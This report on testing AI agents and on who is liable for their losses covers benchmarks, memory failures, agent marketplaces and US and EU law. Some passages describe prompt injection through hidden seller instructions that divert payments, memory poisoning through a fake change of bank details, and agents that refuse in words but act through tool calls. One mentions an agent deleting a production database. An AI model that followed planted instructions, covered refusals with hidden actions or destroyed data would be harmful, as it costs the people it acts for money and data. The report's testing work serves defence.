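Scoring severity helps only if the scale is wide enough. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, then subtract from 1 the violation rate multiplied by the average weight. If a judge counted every failure in the example as a violation and rated the cheap ones low in severity and the payments high, agent A would score 0.975 and agent B 0.968. These scores are almost the same, although agent B loses 41 times as much money. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare, serious failures, but their safety score also uses an average and has the same problem.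 Their counts of violations at each severity level are more useful, because a deployer can multiply them by its own costs.

### Benchmarks that score actions along the way

A grader has to examine the whole run to catch harmful steps that leave no mark on the final database. In the airline tests, Rabanser and colleagues' judge checks for four kinds of violation: making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and letting a customer talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. A spending cap would miss many of these errors, because a refund can be wrong without being large.

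ToolSandbox scores agents using rules written in advance. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it has 1,032 scenarios with 34 tools, and checks both the milestones an agent should reach and the events that must not happen. An agent could fail for messaging the wrong person even if it later completed the task. This method is more repeatable than a model's judgement, but the designers must anticipate every forbidden event.

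AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis also runs, simulates the online applications that businesses use. Its score is the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes without breaking a guardrail. This is closer to what a deployer wants than a plain completion rate, but a low score can reflect unfinished work, broken rules or both.

Other tests focus on risky situations, as Waghmare and Sufi note in their review of related work. ToolEmu studies dangerous actions in an emulated environment, where a mistaken payment moves no real money. AgentDojo, which supplied the attacks in Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, tests resistance to hidden instructions. GAP examines cases in which an agent refuses a request in its reply but carries it out through tool calls, which a test based only on the reply would count as safe.

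Test designers could also classify each harmful action by how reversible it is. Deployers would then know whether an agent's violations were mostly edits they could undo or payments they could not recover.

### What deployers still have to test

Few of these benchmarks directly score whether an agent stays within its mandate, stops when unsure, reports errors and recovers from them, all of which matter for governance.

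τ-bench does test whether an agent follows a policy, but the agent receives that policy at the start. The server purchase went wrong because the spending limit changed during the negotiation. The banking tasks already have a way to simulate something similar. Their scripted customers can introduce new facts partway through, for example by finding one of three missing cards in a jacket pocket after the agent has frozen all of them. A tester could use the same method to lower a spending limit on the third day of a negotiation, then check whether the agent used the new limit when it accepted the offer.

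Rabanser and colleagues ask for a confidence rating after the task is over, which is too late to stop an action. The ratings are also only moderately informative. On the airline tasks, a randomly chosen successful run by GPT-5.5 would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failed run about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi and colleagues found that when a customer's request was unclear, some models settled on an early guess without asking a question. A fair test would pair each task where the agent should stop with a nearly identical one where it should go ahead, so that an agent that always stopped or never stopped would fail half the tasks.

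Benchmarks should score accurate error reports separately because a mistake is cheaper to undo when the buyer learns of it early. An agent that orders the wrong servers would normally get zero for the task whether it admits the mistake or reports success. A grader could compare the agent's final message with its trace and record whether it admitted the mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with tool failures, but their test of recovery was probably easier than it sounds. They trigger a fault in 20% of tool calls, and in the paper's pseudocode the testing software then automatically retries the call up to three times. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The failed call also never takes effect, so retrying is always safe, unlike after the lost confirmations in UndoBench.

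*ReIn* (2026) adapts τ-bench to test recovery from misunderstandings. The agent continues from one of 588 conversation openings in which the customer makes an ambiguous request or asks for something the agent can't do. This is useful, but each opening covers only the first three messages, so the agent usually has to avoid a mistake rather than repair one that has already cost money.

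## Testing agents with memory and agents from different organisations

Most of the tests described so far involve a single agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. A procurement agent that has worked for six months has accumulated notes, and it deals with sellers' agents that its deployer has never examined. Tests run before deployment therefore cover only part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

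### Why one test is not enough

A deployer can settle an agent's model, harness and tools before a test, but the notes the agent will later work from don't exist yet. If a manager tells the agent in March that orders from a supplier need no second quote, then withdraws that permission in May, a test run in January can't show whether the agent will still rely on it in June.

Testing an agent with every possible history isn't feasible, because even twenty notes, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. A tester can instead check the operations through which history affects behaviour: writing, retrieving, updating and forgetting notes.

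### How each memory operation can fail

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested several kinds of agent memory on tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, the agent learns a fact, such as an agreed refund, but must not act on it yet. The final session requires a tool call that depends on the fact but does not repeat it. In the hardest tasks, a session in between changes the fact. Agents without memory never succeeded in the final session, so any success came from memory.

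Writing to memory fails when the system doesn't store what the agent will need. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts with a language model, success on IT tasks that required several facts fell from 100% to 40%. The model missed facts that the rules had caught, and it stored corrupted records that the rules had rejected.

Agents often retrieve notes by how similar their meaning is to the current task, which doesn't show which note is newer. A search for a customer's address can return both the old address and the new one. On tasks with an updated fact, agents using this method succeeded 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 75% to 100% for agents using a store that overwrites old values. Agents using both methods did worse than those using the overwriting store alone, because the search brought the old values back. Each of these figures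 appears to come from only about 20 tasks, but a smaller check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

According to *StaleBench* (2026), sorting results by date usually puts the current fact first if the timestamps are clean, but it leaves outdated facts in the results. Two of the systems in the study had the same top result as each other for every query. When the results didn't show dates, the accuracy of their answers still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another, presumably because of the results further down the list.

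An agent's memory is hardest to update when a new fact makes an old one wrong without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The paper examines one memory system, LightMem, in detail. LightMem found the old entry affected by a new fact in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

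An agent may forget a rule that it still needs. For example, an airline's agent may forget that basic-economy tickets can't be changed by the time a customer asks to change one. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent prevented such a change by supplying reminders from memory.

An agent may also keep conclusions it drew from a fact that has since been corrected. If it noted that a supplier delivers in two days and concluded that the supplier suits urgent orders, correcting the delivery time leaves the conclusion in place. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. When the original fact was corrected but the outdated conclusion stayed in memory, 90.7% of answers were right. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content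 rather than the extra text. The longer a mistake went uncorrected, the more conclusions the agent had built on it.

A system can also fail by deleting too much. Each of the 100 test cases in *PACMI* (2026) contains a chain in which one memory supports a second, which the agent then uses for a third. Each case also includes a related memory that is still valid and another that only resembles the outdated one, so a system that deletes everything related or similar to the outdated memory does badly. A deployer could similarly test the deletion of personal data by removing a record and checking whether the agent can still repeat it or act on it.

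### Planted false memories

A counterparty can also deliberately put false notes into an agent's memory. An email might claim that a supplier has changed its bank details, and an agent that stores the claim in one session could pay the wrong account in a later one. Such an attack is hard to spot because nothing harmful happens in the session where the agent reads the email. Testers can check for this by planting a false record in one session and looking for its effects in a later one.

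Mishra and Mishra did something close to this by adding outdated, contradictory and irrelevant records to customer-support memories. The only statistically clear harm was a drop of 25 percentage points in success for the memory that combined search with a fact store, when outdated records were added at a rate of 30%. Those records imitated ordinary decay, whereas an attacker would choose the content and timing to do the most damage, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to deliberate attacks.

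### Acting on a withdrawn rule

An agent could avoid many of these faults by checking each note against its source, but it rarely has the time or budget to check them all. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. In the procurement version, one note ruled out a low-cost vendor because of unreliable deliveries. That ban had been withdrawn after two later quarters of delivery data, which the agent would discover by looking up the note's source.

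Across 150 runs with six Claude and GPT models, only 36 decisions matched the current record. When Nakayashiki kept the limit at two lookups but made sure that one was for the ban, 146 of 150 matched. The models nearly always followed the correction once they had it, so their main fault was in choosing what to check. Nakayashiki's earlier work had found that agents mostly check the notes that support their existing plan.

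Some remedies worked well in a separate scenario about customer discounts. Agents looked up the outdated ban in 17% of runs when they had two lookups and in 88.7% when they had four. With two lookups, telling agents in one sentence to prefer notes that state a limit on an option they were considering worked about as well as choosing the right note for them. Showing the date of the latest source record made little difference.

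All the outdated notes in these experiments were bans, so mistakes usually led to missed opportunities. An outdated permission could do more harm, as the old spending limit did in the server purchase.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Early memory benchmarks tested recall. LongMemEval, from 2024, has 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens. *Harness the Memory* (2026) lists its question types as extracting information, combining several sessions, handling updated facts, reasoning about time, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. MemoryAgentBench followed in 2025 with about 2,000 questions on four abilities. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) lists these as accurate retrieval, learning during the test, long-range understanding and selective forgetting. The selective forgetting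 questions test whether an agent adopts a revised fact, not whether it can erase one.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems score close to the maximum on LongMemEval and similar tests. Small differences near the top mean little, because the answer keys contain mistakes. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) cites an audit of LoCoMo, another common recall test, that found wrong answers in the key for 99 of 1,540 questions.

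A more basic limitation is that a question cues the agent to remember something. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) criticises most earlier benchmarks for this. In real work, the agent has to notice for itself when it needs to remember something. In one of Rathi and colleagues' tasks, a user who is out early asks for a small latte for pickup. The agent should order from Blue Bottle, because the user once mentioned going there on early mornings, but nothing in the request points to a stored preference.

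DolphinBench has 600 such tasks for three invented professionals, each with a history of about 500,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored highest, at 70.67%, using a memory system made by Mem0, which also created the benchmark. MiniMax M3 scored 47.83% with the same memory system. Supermemory, another of the products tested, did worse with both models than the harness's built-in memory, so adding a memory product can make an agent less accurate.

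The comparison between models may not be entirely fair, because Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.6-Luna could complete it with the relevant messages but not without them. This is a good way to remove impossible tasks, but it also removes any that GPT-5.6-Luna finds too hard and another model might have managed.

MemoryArena, a benchmark by He and colleagues, links actions across sessions. An agent might buy a camera body in one session and need to remember the model when it buys a lens in the next. The benchmark has 701 tasks, each with about seven linked parts. Average success ranged from 9% to 20%, and no agent fully completed any of the group travel plans. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the individual purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. If every purchase had the same 79% chance of being correct, independent of the others,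 it would have completed about 24%. Some purchases must therefore have been much harder than others, probably the later ones, since success fell as tasks went on.

Each MemoryArena task starts with an empty memory, so the benchmark covers notes from a few linked sessions but not memory built up over months of work. The models tested are also no longer the best available.

Low success could mean that agents fail to find the right facts or that they fail to use them. Mishra and Mishra measured the two separately. In 55 tasks, the agent's search returned the correct, updated value, but the agent used it in only 30 of them (55%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because their automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

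Chao and colleagues found a similar gap in conversations. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a new fact quietly invalidates an old one, and tested each in three ways. The new fact either concerned the same thing as the old one, such as a move to another city, or affected it indirectly, as with the broken leg. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 55.2% overall:

| What the model has to do | Example | Same subject | Indirect effect |
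|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the old fact is outdated | "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% |
| Reject a request that assumes the old fact | Plan maintenance for a bike the user rides every day | 30% | 14% |
| Act on the new fact without a prompt | Suggest this week's commute | 71% | 55% |

The low scores for rejecting false assumptions matter for procurement. An employee who writes "order from our approved supplier as usual" may not know that the company has dropped that supplier, and the agent may place the order even if its memory contains the decision.

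Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that compares each incoming fact with older entries and marks the outdated ones. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated facts and rejecting false assumptions. The system scored only 32% and 43% on acting without a prompt, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deployers should therefore test what an agent does with an updated fact, even if it answers questions about the fact correctly.

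### Testing with other organisations' agents

Even a thorough memory test covers only the buyer's own agent. No participant in a marketplace can inspect or copy the others' agents, so none can test the whole system. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap and describe three ways to narrow it.

The buyer can test its agent against simulated counterparties without involving other organisations. These might be copies of its own agent, or seller agents instructed to bargain hard, delay or lie. Simulations are inexpensive, so the buyer can run thousands of negotiations and learn, for instance, whether its agent reveals its budget to a persistent seller. But the results depend on the buyer's guesses about how real sellers' agents work. Copies of the buyer's own agent are especially limited because they behave the way it does.

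A marketplace can also require its participants to test their agents together. Each company then tests against the others' real agents instead of guessing how they behave. But a company could enter a more careful agent than the one it deploys, so the marketplace would have to check that the tested version and settings match those in use. The results also go out of date quickly. If 20 companies each update their agents once a month, some agent changes nearly every working day.

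Joint testing needs a shared environment, where agents can trade without moving real money or goods. The operator records what happens and shares the results. Such testing can reveal problems that no single agent causes. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery. In most rounds, the models quickly used up the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. A shared environment could also show pricing agents settling on high prices without communicating, which a test of one seller would miss.

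Such problems may appear only in long runs between agents whose goals really conflict. Reid and colleagues still consider a permanent test environment for independent companies an open problem. Confidentiality is probably one obstacle, as it is with shared logs, but the environment's operator could give each company its own traces and only summary results for the others.

### Magentic Marketplace

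*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft released as open-source software. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for restaurants or building contractors. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. Each market has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

For each purchase, the researchers calculated the customer's benefit as

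benefit = value × fit − price.

The fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. Buying it for $18 from a restaurant with the required parking gives a benefit of $22. If the restaurant has no parking, the benefit is −$18.

When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

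All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although it was only 4.5-fold in one of their examples, GPT-4.1's choice of contractors. The bias may also have done customers little harm. The businesses in a companion test of search order were identical, and if the offers in this test were also identical, choosing the first was reasonable. Customers would lose out in a market where better offers arrive later. A deployer that tested its buying agent against one simulated seller at a time would not detect this bias.

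The researchers also had some businesses use fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These models are now old, so the results are more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of current risk. The agents also didn't learn from earlier purchases, so the results can't show what happens when a seller's agent remembers how a buyer bargained last time.

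### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real participants and goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated with one another without further human input. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

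Anthropic ran the market four times, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the other runs, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices.

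The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had each model as their agent once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be chance. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to learn that its agent is getting poor deals, and has to compare prices instead.

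Project Deal also illustrates why simulated counterparties should vary. The average price was $18.63 when both sides used Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer. The items may have differed, but a company that tested its agent only against copies of that agent could miss a gap like this.

Some mistakes happened because agents knew too little about the people they acted for. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another invented details about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. The setting was friendly and every agent was a Claude model, so companies with opposing interests and agents from different developers could behave quite differently.

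### When to test again

Because an agent's memory and its counterparties both change, a deployer needs a schedule of tests. One that follows from the faults above could look like this:

| When | What to test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Ordinary tasks with an empty memory and with an invented history, plus negotiations with varied simulated sellers | Weak basic skills, poor handling of updates, a bias towards first offers |
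| After a change of model | The same tasks on a copy of the live memory | Notes that the new model interprets differently |
| After a change of tool | Tasks that use the tool, including errors and cancellations | Notes that describe how the old tool worked |
| After a change of memory system | Actions that depend on updated, withdrawn and deleted facts | Lost facts and old values that have come back |
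| Regularly while in use | A small fixed set of tasks on a copy of the live memory, and a sample of real actions checked against current records | Mistakes that build up when nobody has changed anything |
| When a marketplace or major counterparty changes its agents | Joint tests, or new simulated sellers if there are none | Problems that arise only between agents |

Tests should use simulated tools and a copy of the live memory, so that they don't place real orders or leave test notes in the live memory. If the agent fails a task, the tester can run it again with an empty memory. If the agent then succeeds, one of its notes probably caused the failure, and the tester can find it by removing notes in groups. The copied memory may contain personal data, so it needs the same protection as the original.

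The number of tasks determines which faults a test can find. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and the deployer runs 100 tasks before the change and 100 after, chance would typically shift the measured 10-point difference by about 5 points. The deployer could easily overlook the decline or dismiss it as noise. Using the same tasks both times helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

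The evidence for re-testing is mostly indirect. Mishra and Mishra switched to a more sophisticated fact extractor, which looked like an upgrade but cut success on some IT tasks by 60 points. Repeating the same tasks after the change revealed the drop immediately, while a test limited to customer support would have missed it. Rathi and colleagues found that the best memory system depended on the model and harness, which is a reason to repeat memory tests after changing either. The finding that outdated conclusions multiply while a mistake goes uncorrected supports regular checks even when nothing else has changed.

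These results show that changes can cause large faults and that suitable tests can detect them. But they come from controlled comparisons and don't measure how many faults a schedule like the one above would catch in a working company, or at what cost. A deployer could start to find out by recording, for each fault that reaches a customer or supplier, whether an existing test should have caught it. If no test would have, the deployer could add one.

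## Who is liable when an agent causes a loss

Testing reduces how often an agent makes an expensive mistake, but some will still happen, and someone has to pay for them. In the server purchase, the agent accepted a price of $14,000 the day after the buyer had cut the limit to $10,000. Contract law determines whether the buyer owes the seller that money, and the buyer's other contracts largely determine whether the buyer can pass on any of the loss. An injured outsider usually has no contract with anyone involved and has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts. The details vary by country and by US state.

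### Whether the buyer has to pay the seller

American law has recognised contracts formed by computer programs for a quarter of a century. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. A buyer who uses an agent therefore can't escape a contract just because no human agreed to the price, but the seller still has to show that the agent's acceptance counts as the buyer's.

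The usual guide is agency law, the rules on when one person can make commitments on another's behalf. Courts can apply it to software only by analogy, because a program isn't a legal person. Actual authority, one of the two main kinds that agency law recognises, covers what the agent could reasonably believe its principal wanted. Under the usual American rule, a principal who withdraws this authority must notify the agent, so a human purchaser who hadn't heard about the new limit could still have had authority to spend $20,000 on Thursday. It is unclear whether a software agent counts as notified of a figure that it could have looked up but didn't.

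Even if the seller loses that argument, a signed mandate for $20,000 probably lets it rely on apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led the other side to believe. The buyer would have a much better case if it had sent the seller a revocation, or if the price had been $25,000. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, warns that a company's own setup can make an action look approved when nobody meant to allow it.

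A court may also release a party from a contract if the other side knew, or should have known, that the party was making a serious mistake. That rule is hard to apply when no person on either side was watching. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to do so. On mistake, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected, because the programs always gave the same output for the same input.

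Language-model agents don't behave that predictably, and no programmer chose the price of the servers. The dissenting judge in *Quoine* would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test seems easier to apply to agents. It would help a buyer whose agent ordered 40 servers at a hundred times the usual price, but not in the server purchase, where $14,000 looked like an ordinary price. A marketplace could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in its terms when an agent's acceptance binds its principal and which obvious errors allow either side to cancel the sale.

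### Who bears the overspend

If equivalent servers cost $10,000 elsewhere, the buyer has lost $4,000, or $2,900 if it returns its servers on the terms assumed earlier. Its first option is to claim against the company that supplied the agent software. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over some period. If the buyer pays $200 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most $2,400, and only if the supplier broke the contract. The supplier may reply that the buyer chose to have the agent read its limit only once.

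A negligence claim against the model's developer would face a bigger obstacle, because courts in many US states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially where the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract. The $4,000 is that kind of loss, since nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The buyer will probably bear the overspend unless its contract with the supplier is unusually generous.

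Consumers may be in a similar position. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. The bank's position has some basis in US payment rules, which generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person making it the means of access. Those rules were written for people, so how they apply to software is less clear. A payment scheme that issues the agent a separate credential, as Mastercard's does, at least avoids disputes about shared passwords.

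### A fire next door

Suppose the purchase also causes physical damage. The buyer's procurement agent, developed by company X, asks company Y's agent to find compatible parts. Y's agent picks company Z's agent to write the installation instructions. X's agent leaves out the building's power rating, Y's agent assumes one, and Z's agent writes the instructions without asking whether that rating is correct. The installer follows them, the wiring overheats, and a fire does $100,000 of damage to the flat next door.

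The neighbour could claim in negligence against the buyer, the installer or any of the three developers. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, a staff analysis of a bill on AI defences, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury and resulted in damages. One way to judge a breach is the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

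cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm.

If checking the power rating costs Z $2,000 a year and would prevent a $100,000 fire once every 20 years, Z should have made the check, because it costs less than the expected harm of $5,000 a year. Proving that Z's omission caused this fire is harder, because X's and Y's agents also made mistakes.

Product liability is the other main route. American law separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is too dangerous. A maker is strictly liable for manufacturing defects, meaning it pays even if it was careful. For design defects, courts commonly weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is much closer to asking whether the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit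 expects claims that vendors didn't warn deployers about foreseeable risks of letting an agent act alone, but thinks ordinary negligence may become the dominant approach because it is more flexible.

### What California's AB 316 forbids

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from asserting as a defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the rule applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It therefore covers the buyer, as a user, as well as X, Y and Z.

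The defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version of the bill might exclude this evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The California Legislature records that amendments in September 2025 then clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

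In the case of the fire, X cannot argue that its agent left out the power rating of its own accord, but it can argue that it couldn't have foreseen the omission or that Y should have noticed the gap. The autonomy and foreseeability arguments are hard to separate, because an agent's autonomy is often why its developer couldn't foresee what it would do. Courts will have to decide how far X can rely on the agent's autonomy as evidence that the omission was unforeseeable.

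AB 316 also doesn't help the neighbour prove anything. The committee's analysis notes that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claim, and that the committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, describes it as a powerful guardrail. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, called it a small step, which is closer to the text.

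### Decisions so far

The best-known case involving the autonomy defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, but the airline required passengers to apply before flying. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

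The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information. It didn't buy anything or negotiate with another company's software. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In both cases, one company's system addressed the public directly, and it was obvious whose system it was.

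A US court allowed discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, PYMNTS reports. Under that theory, a supplier could be directly liable alongside its customers. The court had not found that Workday discriminated against anyone when it let the claims continue. "Agent" is used here in its legal sense, so the ruling doesn't depend on whether the tool could plan or act by itself.

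Courts therefore have some experience with AI outputs but little with losses that several companies' agents cause together. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that takes the same general position as *Moffatt*, that autonomy alone shouldn't create a gap in responsibility. This is easy to accept for the buyer's own agent, but after the fire the neighbour still needs to know which of several companies to pursue and for how much.

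### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

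Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property that is at least partly for private use | Yes, except the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Loss or corruption of data used for work, even partly | No |
| Loss or corruption of purely private data | Yes, if restoring the data costs something or the loss causes other material harm |
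| Money lost without injury or damage of the kinds above | No |

The buyer can't use the Directive to recover its $4,000, because it is a company and the loss is purely financial. PocketOS, whose production database an agent deleted, would also have had no claim for its business data. The neighbour could have a claim if the flat is a private home and one of the agents was defective. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. An agent that only negotiates a bad deal wouldn't meet that definition, even if the buyer were a consumer.

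Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A claimant in an AI case can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the system works. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

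Much like AB 316, the Directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Neither a third party's contribution nor a contract can reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If an attacker exploited a security flaw in an agent, for example, the manufacturer would still owe the victim full compensation. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers of language models are likely to try this defence, since their models' behaviour is often hard to predict.

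Liability is also harder to assign when agents work in chains. X is liable for a defective component that it integrated into its product or allowed someone else to integrate. Under the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. So if X's agent can contact any other agent through an open protocol, X can argue that Y's agent was never a component of its product. The neighbour could then claim against Y, or argue that X's agent was unsafe because X should have expected it to work with unreliable agents.

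### The directive that the EU withdrew

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier by letting a victim who had shown fault and harm rely on a presumption that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). National negligence law still applies, but without that presumption.

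The withdrawal matters most for claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a business's claim against a careless deployer for lost data. It probably changes little for the overspend, because the proposal would have made fault easier to prove but wouldn't have required countries to compensate purely financial losses that their law otherwise excludes.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act mainly sets duties that authorities enforce, so it is a poor substitute for a right to compensation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of harm during testing, before a product is on sale. The Product Liability Directive may not cover such harm, because a manufacturer isn't liable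 if it proves it hadn't placed the product on the market or put it into service.

### Whether existing doctrines can cope

Legal scholars disagree about how much tort law has to change to deal with AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents resemble ordinary products in most respects and that only targeted changes are needed. The developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, through its choice of training data, design and safeguards, and it can spread the cost through its prices. But a user who understands the risks and uses the agent anyway should also be liable. Otherwise, developers might hold back imperfect tools that careful users would find useful.

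*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), a shorter version for the legal site Lawfare, describes two such changes. Courts could treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. They could also borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases, which sets damages at the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. Suppose Z was careless, but there is only a 40% chance that better instructions would have prevented the fire. The neighbour would get nothing from Z under the ordinary rule, which requires causation to be more likely than not, but would get $40,000 under the loss-of-chance rule. If the probability were 60%, the neighbour would get the full $100,000 under the ordinary rule and only $60,000 under the loss-of-chance rule.

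Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this approach breaks down when one company's agent picks another's while a task is under way. Three doctrines cause trouble:

- The component parts doctrine in product liability assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. X never chose Y's or Z's agent, so it is unclear whether X assembled anything.
- *Respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that it requires a principal who authorised the specific actions, and that this chain of authority breaks between companies.
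- Joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed, which a plaintiff can't get if nobody recorded the handoffs.

The second argument relies on too narrow a reading of the doctrine. A delivery company can be liable for a driver's speeding even if it has forbidden speeding, because the driver was doing the company's work. A better objection is that the doctrine usually doesn't cover independent contractors, and another company's agent looks more like a contractor than an employee. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies loses the autonomy defence. On a plain reading, all three lose it, but the law leaves a gap because each can still blame the other two.

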